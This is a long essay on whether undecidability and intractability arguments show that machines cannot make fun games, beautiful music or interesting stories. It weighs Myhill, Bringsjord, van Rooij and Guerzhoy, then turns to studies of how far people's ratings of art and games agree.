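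The argument would work with a richer set of constraints. "A section of x beats followed by a section of y beats lasts as long as a section of z beats" is the equation x + y = z. "x bars of y beats last as long as a section of z beats" is xy = z. With enough constraints like these, and some sections of fixed length, a composer could express any polynomial equation. No algorithm could then tell, for every list of constraints, whether any piece satisfies it. The argument requires that sections can be arbitrarily long. If the piece must end within an hour, a program can try all the possibilities.

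The tuning claim is weaker. In just intonation, the frequencies of notes are related by ratios of small whole numbers. Young says that no algorithm can determine whether suitable ratios exist for a seven-note scale with a perfect fifth, a ratio of 3:2, between each pair of successive notes, but multiplying by 3/2 six times, starting from 1, produces them: 1, 3/2, 9/4, 27/8, 81/16, 243/32 and 729/64. Halving the larger numbers as needed brings all seven notes into one octave.

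The general problem is also decidable. Every ratio is a product of powers of primes, and multiplying ratios adds the powers, so each tuning requirement of this kind becomes a set of linear equations in whole numbers, which standard methods can solve. These methods can also show that no solution exists. For example, twelve perfect fifths can never make exactly seven octaves, because 3 to the power of 12, which is odd, would have to equal 2 to the power of 19, which is even.

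Young's last claim is about composers who invent their own systems of rules. It uses Horn clauses, which roughly have the form "if these things hold, then so does that". An algorithm can quickly tell whether such rules are consistent when they involve only a finite list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether C follows G. The problem becomes undecidable when rules can build ever larger expressions, as in "if a phrase is allowed, so is that phrase followed by its mirror image". Young cites proofs for these more powerful rules but describes the musical ones as if they were the simple, decidable kind. Some composers' systems may well be undecidable, but Young hasn't shown that ordinary ones are.

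Young does not conclude from this that machines can't compose. Where exact methods fail, Young recommends rules of thumb and machine learning, much as human composers rely on experiment.

### Beauty beyond any list

Rice's theorem applies only to exact properties of programs. In 1952 the logician John Myhill took ideas from the same branch of mathematics and applied them to beauty. In *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic*, he sorted ideas into three classes:

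- **Effective:** a mechanical procedure can tell, in every case, whether the idea applies. Being a prime number is an example.
- **Constructive:** a program can list everything to which the idea applies, even if nothing can rule out the rest. "Program that stops" is an example, since a search like McCarthy's finds each one eventually.
- **Prospective:** no program can do either. Truth in arithmetic is an example, because Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any program listing only arithmetical truths misses some.

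Myhill thought beauty was prospective. As a counterpart to Gödel's theorem, he proposed that no school of art could allow all beauty while excluding all ugliness.

Myhill's classes help to show that a task can be well-defined even when its goal is undecidable. McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem requires a test that confirms correct answers, but the test may run forever on wrong ones, so constructive ideas meet the definition. Suppose that "fun" meant "eventually starts *Tetris*". No algorithm could decide this for every game, but anyone could confirm that a game was fun by running it until *Tetris* appeared. Making a fun game would then be a well-defined task in McCarthy's sense, even though fun was undecidable. If beauty is prospective, no such test exists for it, so "make something beautiful" is not well-defined in McCarthy's sense.

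However, Myhill offered an analogy rather than a proof. Gödel could prove something about arithmetical truth because it has an exact definition, and nobody has a comparable definition of beauty. Every school of art plausibly leaves out some beautiful things, but schools of art are small, and their failures don't show that every possible program would fail.

Peter Kugel developed the idea for music in a 1990 article, *Myhill's Thesis*, arguing that musical thinking may involve more than computing. He was interested in trial-and-error procedures, which give an answer, may later change it, and count as correct if they eventually settle on the right one. For example, such a procedure can begin by guessing that a program will run forever and change its answer if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and is eventually right about every program, but an observer may never know that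 the current answer is final. This is a good description of a composer who keeps revising a piece without being sure it is finished. But an ordinary computer can also revise its guesses, so the comparison doesn't show that composers have an ability machines lack.

Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, made a related argument about typefaces. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had proposed describing letterforms with a large number of parameters. Hofstadter replied, by analogy with mathematical logic, that no such set of parameters could capture the essence of any semantic category. On this view, there will always be another way to draw an A that the parameters can't produce. That could be true even if a designer could use them to draw elegant As for a lifetime.

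The philosopher Feng Peng is more optimistic. In *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026), Feng argues that beauty may be hard to put into words and still be recognisable, which would leave it open to computation. But Feng mostly uses "beauty" to refer to style or features rather than as a term of praise. A program might therefore learn to recognise the Baroque style without being able to tell a good Baroque painting from a bad one, and Myhill was concerned with the second ability.

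### The argument from interesting stories

Myhill's prospective class is close to an exact notion in computability theory, the productive set. A set is productive if an algorithm can take any program that lists only members of the set and produce a member that the program doesn't list. So no program can list all the members and nothing else.

The standard example, given by Augusto (2026) in *Beyond the Turing Threshold*, is the set of programs that run forever when given their own text. Suppose that a program L stops only on members of this set. If L stopped on its own text, L would be in the set and so would run forever on its own text, which is a contradiction. So L runs forever on its own text, which makes it a member of the set that L never stops on. The algorithm for finding a missing member is trivial here, because it can always return L.

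The fun games form a productive set under at least one exact definition, which counts a game as fun only if nothing ever spoils it, however long people play. A modified version of the earlier game starts *Tetris* at once, runs P in the background, and goes permanently blank if P stops. This version is fun exactly when P runs forever. Since the programs that never stop form a productive set, the fun games do too. A definition that only considered the first hour would avoid this result too.

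The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used productive sets to attack Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that people can compute by an effective method. The argument, which Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas defended in *On the Provability, Veracity, and AI-Relevance of the Church–Turing Thesis* (2006), goes roughly as follows:

1. The set of interesting stories is productive.
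2. People can effectively decide which stories are interesting.
3. So people can effectively decide a set that no Turing machine can decide, and Church's thesis is false.

The argument is valid, but there are problems with its premises. If a machine could decide which stories are interesting, it could go through all possible texts and list the interesting ones. But no program can list every member of a productive set, so if the interesting stories form such a set, no machine can decide which stories belong to it.

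The first premise, that the set of interesting stories is productive, requires a single algorithm that can take any program, however complicated, that lists only interesting stories and return an interesting story the program misses. The premise is appealing because a good writer can take a published recipe for interesting stories and write an interesting story that breaks it, but doing so for a few recipes is not evidence that such an algorithm exists. If one did exist, it could itself write new interesting stories, which would count against the claim that machines can't.

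For the second premise, Bringsjord took it as a plain fact that "a normal, well-adjusted human computist can effectively decide" whether a story is interesting, and he told readers who doubted it to try it for themselves. Smith (2007) replied in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, a review of the collection in which the paper appeared, that effective decidability "is a term of art". It requires a particular kind of step-by-step procedure, not just some way of deciding, and readers who find a story interesting can't tell by introspection whether they are using such a procedure. Smith also doubted whether the idea of an interesting story is definite enough for people to decide every case.

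Smith is right about the meaning of "effective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that logicians don't use the word in its everyday sense. The logician Elliott Mendelson, quoted in Anand's *Is there a duality in the classical acceptance of non-constructive, foundational, concepts*, required that an algorithm need no ingenuity and not depend on "any empirical or random factors". Judging a story seems to depend on both kinds of factor. A reader draws on years of experience, and may be bored by a story that would have gripped them on another day.

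Smith's point leaves Bringsjord with a dilemma. If readers judge stories by following exact instructions that take no insight, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't do the same. If they use insight, their method isn't effective, and Church's thesis doesn't apply to it. Bringsjord could accept the second option and say that people can do things no machine can. That would be a striking claim about minds, but it would not refute Church's thesis, and it would still need the doubtful first premise. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, a later paper by Bringsjord and Sundar G., disputes Smith's attempt to prove the thesis, not his point about stories.

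The premises are also hard to reconcile. As Augusto notes, every finite set is decidable, because a program can contain a list of its members. There are finitely many stories under a million characters long. If each either is or isn't interesting, some program sorts them perfectly, even though nobody knows how to write it. So the set of interesting stories can be productive only if it includes arbitrarily long stories. But people can judge only stories they have time to read, so Bringsjord's second premise is most believable for short stories, for which no undecidability result is possible.

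### Making a work without judging them all

If Bringsjord's first premise is true after all, a machine could go on writing interesting stories forever, because every productive set has an infinite subset that a program can list. Augusto's proof starts with a program that lists nothing. The algorithm that makes the set productive supplies a member that this program misses. A new program lists that member, and the algorithm supplies another. The next program lists both, and so on. Every step is mechanical, so one program can carry out the whole process. That program never runs out of new members to list, although it never lists the entire set. *How Much Partiality Is Needed for a Theory of Computability?* (2023) contains a similar theorem for a variant of productive sets.

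The theorem guarantees an endless supply of good works, but they may not differ in interesting ways. A program can list infinitely many fun games by printing a different number on the title screen of *Tetris* each time. So the theorem is no evidence that machines are creative. It does mean that even if the good works form a productive set, it doesn't follow that a machine can't keep making them.

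Logicians call an infinite set immune if no program can list infinitely many of its members without also listing things outside the set. One example is the set of strings that no program shorter than the string itself can print. Productive sets are never immune, so if the good stories form a productive set, some program can list infinitely many of them without listing anything else. Even when a set is immune, a program can print any finite number of its members, so if a good game exists, so does a program that prints it.

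The hard part is finding that program. A machine might generate only short platform levels, discard any that a simulated player can't finish, and test the rest on people. Whether it can learn which levels people will like is a question about learning from examples. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) found that surprisingly many sceptical arguments about language models appear to invoke uncomputability but are actually claims about learnability.

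Human designers work the same way. No designer can tell, for every hidden program P, whether a blank screen will turn into *Tetris*. They build games whose behaviour they mostly understand, play them, and fix what goes wrong. Nobody has demonstrated a general ability to predict which programs stop, and designers have made plenty of good games without it. Someone who believes that minds can do more than Turing machines might still deny that Rice's theorem limits people.

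Bringsjord didn't think that undecidability ruled out machine-written stories either. He and David Ferrucci built Brutus, a program that produced stories about betrayal, while maintaining that "human (literary) creativity is beyond computation". Wardrip-Fruin (2008, *EP 7.3*) recounts that a website asked visitors to pick out Brutus's story from five, the other four written by people. Only 25 percent of the 2,000 voters succeeded, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

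That result is weaker evidence about machine writing than it seems. Wardrip-Fruin examined how Brutus worked and found that Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written the characters, their plans and the events by hand, along with a story outline so detailed that it nearly fixed the order of the sentences. The program's formal definition of betrayal only matched characters its makers had already designed to fit it. Brutus could produce a story that readers mistook for a person's work, but people had made most of the choices that made it worth reading.

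## Arguments from intractability

Even if good works exist and people can recognise them, finding one might take too long. Almost none of the files that could be games are any good, and a machine searching through them might need longer than the age of the universe to reach a playable one. On this view, "make a fun game" has a good test, but no machine can find anything that passes it in a practical amount of time.

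Intractability is a weaker claim than undecidability and easier to believe. It is also harder to prove, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the machine starts with and what it has to produce.

### Easy to judge, hard to make

A popular comparison links the P versus NP question to the fact that most people can enjoy a symphony but very few can write one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Problems in NP only have to be quick to check. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. According to the comparison, if they were, anyone who could appreciate a symphony could compose one.

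Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the exact conjecture from the looser idea that whatever a machine can check efficiently, it can also compute efficiently. Symphonies and games fit only the looser idea. A problem belongs to NP only if there is a checking program that runs quickly and always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. No such program exists for fun, because someone has to play the game to find out whether it is fun, and another player may disagree.

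Suppose a model trained to judge games supplied the missing test of fun, and could score any game in a second. Deciding whether any game of a given size scores above 90 would then be an NP problem, because the model could quickly check any proposed game. If P equalled NP and an algorithm solved these problems quickly in practice, a machine could find a high-scoring game, though people might not enjoy it.

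Finding a game that scores highly with an arbitrary judge is NP-hard, because a judge could read part of the game's file as a list of true/false values and give a high score only if they satisfy a difficult logical formula. This argument relies on contrived judges, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for a judge trained on players' ratings.

The comparison also assumes that making something means searching through every possibility, but a fast algorithm doesn't have to search at all. The blog post gives a made-up rule for deciding whether a network contains a group of k people who all know each other. It involves calculating numbers called eigenvalues from the table of who knows whom, and the answer is yes if particular pairs of them are far enough apart. The rule doesn't work, but anyone who wants to prove that P and NP differ has to rule out every such method. Composers don't go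 through all possible scores either, so the number of possible scores is a poor guide to how long composing takes. According to Computational Complexity, AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, although no one has settled the conjecture.

### Searching by ear

The composer Michael Gogins has found searching laborious in practice. In *Metamathematics of Algorithmic Composition* (2023), he describes writing music with programs controlled by numerical settings. Changing one setting can change every note of a piece. With the right settings, one of these programs can produce any finite score.

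Gogins wanted a map of the settings, coloured by some feature of the music that each setting produces, so that a composer could zoom in on promising regions. The map is easy to draw, but someone or something has to evaluate the piece at every point. With ten parameters and ten possible values for each, there are ten billion pieces. If each piece lasts three minutes, one listener would need about 57,000 years to hear them all, and an eleventh parameter would raise that to 570,000.

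A map of musical quality also requires quality to be objective, at least in the sense that the composer always gives the same piece the same value. Hume's reader prefers Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, so he would need a new map once his taste had changed.

In practice, Gogins picks one parameter, listens to pieces made with several values, and keeps the best value. Gogins then does the same with another parameter and goes back to the first, because the best value for one depends on the others. Trying ten values of each of ten parameters three times would mean listening to 300 pieces, which would take fifteen hours. Gogins finds this too tedious for more than a few parameters, but reports that two or three "sweet spots" can improve the music a surprising amount.

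This method can miss the best piece, because it stops when no single change improves the piece it has. It still finds pieces worth keeping, so the intractability of the full map doesn't make composing intractable. Gogins also suggests making the space smaller. People consider only a vanishingly small part of what a universal program can produce musical, so a program that works with chord progressions instead of separate notes wastes less time on noise.

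### Games that are hard to play

In *Depth and Design*, Koster (2018) reported that the games audiences call fun are strongly associated with high computational difficulty, PSPACE-complete or above. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists think they are harder than anything in NP. One example is deciding whether a *Sokoban* puzzle, in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse of any size, has a solution.

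The association fits Koster's theory that fun comes from learning, because players can keep getting better at a game that no shortcut solves.

Koster gave no figures for the association, and added that complex games are often not fun. One textbook PSPACE-complete game, which people don't play for fun, has two players take turns setting the variables of a long logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. The card game *Set*, one of Koster's examples, is easy for a computer but fun for people. Players race to spot matching groups of three among twelve cards. A computer can check all 220 groups at once, but people find some kinds of match much easier to see than others, which gives them something to be good at. Koster also quotes the designer Dan Cook's objection that any measure of depth without a "psychological filter" will pick out games that interest a machine and bore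 a person.

A better candidate, which Koster takes from Lantz and colleagues, is that a deep game has many levels of strategy short of perfect play, each better than the last. A game lacks these levels if it is so regular that one simple strategy wins, or so irregular that no strategy helps. This definition is closer to what players mean by depth, but Koster points out that it leaves out games like rock-paper-scissors, in which every strategy loses to some other.

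A game that is hard to play need not be hard to make. The inventors of Go didn't have to work out perfect play. A designer can make a *Sokoban* puzzle by putting the crates in their final positions and pulling them backwards to a starting position, which guarantees a solution without the designer having to solve the puzzle. Someone given only the finished puzzle might struggle to tell whether it could be solved, so here, unlike with the symphony, making is easier than checking.

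### Briefs that no game can meet

Some requests cannot be fulfilled with any amount of computing power. In *Cursed Problems in Game Design*, Jaffe (2019) calls a design problem cursed if it is unsolvable because the game's promises to its players conflict.

One example is a free-for-all fighting game that is meant to let people both concentrate on fighting well and play to win. Players who want to win will make alliances, gang up on the leader and pretend to be weak, so the best fighter loses to the player who is best at politics. Similarly, in a cooperative board game such as *Pandemic*, the team is most likely to win if its best strategist makes all the decisions, but then the other players only move pieces.

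Jaffe distinguishes intractable problems from those that are merely hard. Players of *No Man's Sky* were promised millions of planets with varied, lively ecosystems, and many were disappointed when it came out. But millions of planets can still be interesting. The game needed better software for generating them and a huge amount of work, and an expansion a year later made great progress. *Diablo III* was meant to offer both the excitement of finding rare treasure and a market where players could buy and sell what they found. These goals conflicted, because once anyone could buy a magic sword, finding one was only as exciting as its price. The developers eventually removed the market.

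A brief is infeasible if nothing could meet it, and hard if something could but finding it takes a lot of computation. Faster computers only help with hard briefs. An infeasible brief can still be well-defined. For example, any number can be checked against the brief "Find an even prime number greater than two", even though no number meets it.

Jaffe's examples are persuasive, though they rest on arguments about how players behave, and Jaffe admits that whether a problem counts as cursed depends partly on how someone frames the promises. The examples also show that designers can resolve the conflict by giving something up. *Super Smash Bros.* adds random items and hazards, so players can't fully control the fighting or the result, and people love it. *Diplomacy* makes the alliances the point of the game. A machine with a cursed brief could do the same, but it would have to find out which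 promise the user would rather give up.

"Make a fun game" has no such conflict, and thousands of existing games satisfy it, but "make a game that everyone finds fun" might well be cursed. According to Jaffe, a long-lived game also can't fully satisfy both the wish for a simple game and the wish for a complex one.

### A theorem about learning from people

Existing games prove that people can make fun games, but not that a machine could learn to. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They accept that machines can master a narrow task with fixed rules, such as chess, but apply their conclusion to broad abilities such as language, perception and reasoning. Making and judging stories or games draws on all of these. If their argument is right, a machine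 can't learn to write like a novelist or to predict what readers will like.

They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free examples, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something that a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*, which represents human behaviour. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would therefore be human-like with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that does slightly better:

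Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The learning method only has to succeed with probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

For instance, a situation might be a description of two games, and the behaviour might be a player's choice between them. If descriptions are 1,000 bits long and ε is 1/*n*, the program has to be right 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This requirement is so weak that a proof that no practical method can meet it would be a very strong negative result.

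The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples are strings with a label of 0 or 1, and there is a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some fast program below a certain size predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but its intractability follows from a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues then goes as follows:

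1. Suppose that the engineer has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, then a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

Such a method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the engineer does not have one. Like most results of this kind, the argument assumes that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve NP-hard problems.

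Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the second step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate, including ones unrelated to human behaviour. A method that is good at learning human behaviour might be useless on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, but it needed to show that every fast method fails on the particular distribution that describes human behaviour.

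Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof would change if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. The proof would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their distribution isn't completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement rules out too little, because a fast program can also generate gibberish that no person would produce.

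Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms with pen and paper. Someone could encrypt messages with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the results without seeing the key. So human behaviour probably includes some things that no machine can learn, but this doesn't suggest that a child's choice between two platform games is one of them. Guerzhoy adds that real learning methods have built-in biases towards certain patterns, which can make a problem easy that would be hopeless for a blind search. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had biases that suited photographs. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like behaviour to be unlearnable.

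Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. There is also direct evidence that machines can meet the success condition. Suppose the situation is a page of text and the behaviour is the next word. A word picked at random from the dictionary almost never fits, while a language model trained on human writing usually picks one that does. Van Rooij and colleagues think impressions like this come from lenient testing, and that AI will always be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But the number of possible situations is itself exponential, so a program that was wrong about one page in a hundred would be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be far better than chance.

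Van Rooij and Guest still treat the theorem as an established result. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they cite it when they warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants, and they don't discuss the objection about the distribution. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press release about the article, van Rooij says that however much companies spend on training, their systems "won't even be able to get close" to human cognition. The warning may be good advice anyway, since a program can predict what people do without explaining it, but someone who wants a fun game only needs the prediction.

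Guerzhoy also points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the Earth, a physical system, produced people who use language. If no physical process could do that with reasonable resources, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the idea that human abilities are intractable to produce by any means, though evolution didn't learn them from a set of examples. Game designers are a closer parallel because they learn largely by playing other people's games. This takes them years rather than eons, although they start with brains that evolution has already shaped.

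### The hardest case and the best work

Guerzhoy compares the theorem's misuse to a mistake about logical formulas. Deciding whether a formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables is NP-hard in general, but it can always be done quickly if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve only two variables. So the hardness of the general problem doesn't show that a particular formula is hard. Likewise, anyone who applies a hardness proof to games has to show that making games involves the hard cases.

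Game designers can also drop an idea that turns out to be a hard case, whereas a delivery company has to visit every address on its list.

Much of the difficulty also disappears when people stop asking for the best. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a quick method gets within a factor of two of the shortest tour, provided that going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third:

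1. Find the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which is easy to do.
2. Travel round the whole network, using each road twice.
3. Skip any city already visited, and go straight to the next new one.

If one road is removed from the shortest tour, the remaining roads still connect every city, so the shortest network connecting the cities can't be longer than the shortest tour. Travelling each road in that network twice therefore gives a route at most double the length of the shortest tour, and the shortcuts can't make it longer. If the shortest tour is 1,000 kilometres, this method always finds one of 2,000 kilometres or less.

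Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easy. If the distances in the travelling salesman problem are air fares, which can be cheaper with a change of planes, then guaranteeing a tour within any fixed multiple of the cheapest is NP-hard too. Nobody can prove that approximately maximizing fun is easy or hard until someone defines fun exactly. In practice, studios regularly finish games that people enjoy without having to prove that no better game exists.

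### One good game in fifty

The time needed to find a good game depends heavily on where the candidates come from. For example, if one candidate in a billion were a good game and each took an hour of play to judge, a blind search would take a billion hours on average, or about 114,000 years.

Now suppose that a trained generator makes one good game in every 50. The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (49/50) to the power of *n*, so it takes 149 tries to have a 95 percent chance of at least one good game. One person could play all 149 in about four working weeks. The space of possible games is as big as before, but the generator samples from a part of it where good games are much more common. Training the generator also takes work, some of which is checking its attempts.

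The calculation assumes the tries are independent. If the generator makes one good game in 50 on average because it handles two per cent of requests perfectly and the rest terribly, most users could try 149 times without getting a good game.

It also assumes that someone can pick out the good game. Suppose a tester approves 90 percent of good games but also 10 percent of bad ones. The 149 candidates contain about three good games and 146 bad ones, so the tester will approve about three good games and fifteen bad ones. An approved game has a 16 percent chance of being good. If a second tester with the same accuracy also approves it, the chance rises to 62 percent, and with a third it reaches 94 percent. When only one candidate in a billion is good, a game needs ten approvals in a row to be more likely good than bad.

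Extra testers help this much only if they make different mistakes. If they all overrate the same bad games, as ten copies of one trained judge would, approvals after the first add no information.

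## Rating studies: how far people agree and how well models predict them

A panel of testers can pick out good games only if its members mostly agree about which games are good. Researchers can measure this agreement without defining "fun" or "beautiful" by asking many people to rate the same works. If the ratings are similar, "make something these people will rate highly" gives a machine one target, but if they split, someone has to choose among several targets.

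### The parts of a rating

Suppose a player gives a game 8 out of 10. Statisticians treat the score as a sum:

rating = overall average + work + rater + (work × rater) + noise

The work term is how far the game's average rating is above or below the average for all games. The rater term is how generous this player is with scores. The work-by-rater term is how much more or less this player likes this particular game than the first two terms predict, as when a chess player enjoys a slow strategy game that bores most people. Noise covers whatever would change if the player rated the game again next week. The 8 might be an overall average of 5, plus 1 for a good game, plus 0.5 for a generous rater, plus 2 for a personal liking, minus 0.5 for a bad mood.

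A machine that gives everyone the same game can raise all their scores only through the work term. The work-by-rater terms for any one game average to zero, so if some players rate it above the shared verdict, others rate it below. A machine that makes a different game for each player can also raise scores through the work-by-rater term.

Researchers compare the variance of the work term, which measures shared taste, with the variance of the work-by-rater term, which measures private taste. People have to rate everything twice, because otherwise researchers can't tell a lasting personal preference from a passing mood. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces twice, and their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between different people was 0.79. For how dominant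 a face looked, people's correlation with themselves was 0.62 but with each other only 0.37, so much of the disagreement about dominance was stable personal opinion.

### Abstract art and faces

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied this method to pictures. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and came back a week later to do it again. About half of them gave their own opinions, and the rest guessed what other people would like. These are the variances for the women who gave their own opinions, leaving out some tiny effects of the session:

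| Part of the rating | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Work or face (shared taste) | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Work × rater (private taste) | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Rater | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Private taste therefore made up 74 percent of taste in abstract art (1.34 / (1.34 + 0.46)) and 36 percent of taste in faces.

These figures give a rough idea of what a single output can achieve. Suppose that tastes follow a bell curve and a machine supplies a picture from the top 2 percent or so by shared taste, two standard deviations above the average. The average rating would rise by about 1.4 points. If the machine knew each viewer's taste and gave each one a picture from their own top 2 percent, ratings would rise by 2.7 points. For faces the gains would be 2.2 and 2.7 points. In general, the fraction of the personalised gain that one output can deliver to everyone is

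√(shared ÷ (shared + private))

which comes to about a half for abstract art and four-fifths for faces.

The split between shared and private taste depends on which works a study includes. Adding fifty photographs of blank walls would increase the shared part, because almost everyone would rate them low. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture of liked and disliked works, since using similar works makes private taste look more important. Their raters were similar in age and background, and a more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

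Abstract art may also be an unusually hard case. Earlier studies they cite found more agreement about representational art than about abstract art, and Vessel and colleagues found more agreement about faces and landscapes than about artworks and architecture. A machine asked for a beautiful landscape therefore has a more widely shared standard to meet than one asked for a good abstract painting.

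Music may be hard for a similar reason, although this is a proposed explanation more than a measured result. According to *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, tastes diverge because a work offers several kinds of pleasure at once. A listener may enjoy a piece for its tempo, its harmony, the musician's skill or the sadness it brings on, and two people who notice all the same things can still weigh them differently.

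### How averages hide disagreement

An average can be very stable even when the people behind it disagree. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of a single rater, or roughly the correlation between two of them:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.3, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of 6/6.7, or about 0.90. A second panel of 20 similar people would put the works in nearly the same order, because averaging cancels out private taste and noise. Yet one member's ratings would explain only 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in another's. Even a model that predicted the shared verdict perfectly would explain only 30 percent of the variation in one person's ratings.

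In the abstract art ratings, for example, the correlation between two women's ratings was only about 0.2, but the formula predicts a reliability of 0.92 for the average of 48 raters, which is the figure Leder and colleagues report. They warn that it greatly overstates agreement. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* similarly criticizes most research on face preferences for averaging the ratings and so studying only the shared part.

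The women who guessed other people's taste had much the same task as a model that predicts ratings. The correlation between their average guesses and the other group's average opinions was 0.98 for faces but 0.64 for abstract art. Both sets of averages were reliable, so noise can't explain much of the shortfall for abstract art. The abstract paintings had a fairly stable order of popularity, but people had trouble guessing it.

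### How fun a new game looks

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, collected ratings of fun for 121 two-player board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games are variations on noughts and crosses, with different board sizes and different numbers of pieces that make a row. Some have odder rules, such as making the player who completes a row lose. One group of 238 people estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. Another 246 people rated how fun each game was, from 0 to 100, compared with other games of this kind. Each game received about 20 answers to each question. Participants had to think about a game for at least a minute and could try out moves on a practice board, but they didn't play against anyone.

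The highest-rated game averaged 72.4 and uses a five-by-five board on which three in a row loses. The lowest-rated game averaged 6.5 and uses the same board, but two in a row wins, so the first player can always win on their second move.

Noughts and crosses itself averaged 51.4, but raters disagreed widely. The standard deviation was 29.5, about what one would get by picking numbers from 0 to 100 at random. With that much spread, the average of 20 raters has a standard error of more than six points, so the gap between the most popular game and the second, which scored 70.2, means very little. For some games, the ratings had two peaks, with one cluster of people expecting to enjoy the game and another expecting not to. The average then falls between the clusters and describes few of the raters, so a designer would do better to treat them as two audiences.

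The researchers split the raters into random halves and compared the two halves' averages. The squared correlation was 0.60 for fun and 0.82 for the game's expected payoff, which is the first player's chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With ten raters in each half, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation between two individuals of about 0.26 for fun and 0.49 for payoff. These estimates are rough because the researchers dropped the most unusual tenth of the answers for each game, which raises the measured agreement, and because some raters are more generous than others, which lowers it. Some of the agreement about fun also comes from hopeless games like the one that ends on the second move, so people would probably agree less about a set of decent games.

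People gave quite different answers about the games' payoffs, even though each game has a definite result under perfect play, which the researchers could calculate or estimate for 78 of them. So disagreement about fun doesn't by itself prove that there is no fact about how fun a game is, only that individual ratings are a poor guide to it.

#### Predicting fun from simulated play

Collins and colleagues also tried to explain what the raters agreed about. They built a simulated novice, the Intuitive Gamer, which looks only one move ahead. It gives each empty square a score:

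score = 2^(length of own line) + 2^(length of opponent's line blocked − ½) + 2^(closeness to the centre)

Closeness runs from 0 in the corners to 1 in the middle, and a move earns a bonus if it wins or stops the opponent from winning. The program picks a square at random, with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the score. Making a line of three adds 8 to the score and blocking one adds about 5.7, so, other things being equal, the program is about ten times as likely to make a line as to block one.

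The researchers had the program play each game many times and measured three things:

- **Balance:** how close the results come to each player winning half the games, with no draws.
- **Reward for thinking:** how often the simulated novice beats an opponent who moves at random.
- **Length:** how many moves the game takes, with very short and very long games counting against it.

A formula combining these explained 57 percent of the variation in the games' average fun ratings. Removing balance worsened its predictions the most. When the researchers fitted the formula to half of the games, it explained about 62 percent of the variation in the other half, so its accuracy was not limited to the games used to fit it.

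The researchers describe 57 percent as close to the most that any model could explain, because one half of the raters explained only 60 percent of the variation in the other half's averages. The true limit is probably higher, because both halves' averages contain noise that a perfect prediction would not. If 0.60 is the plain squared correlation between the halves, a perfect prediction would explain about 77 percent of the variation in one half's averages (the square root of 0.60). Even so, three simple measures predict much of the shared part of the ratings for this narrow family of games.

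#### After playing

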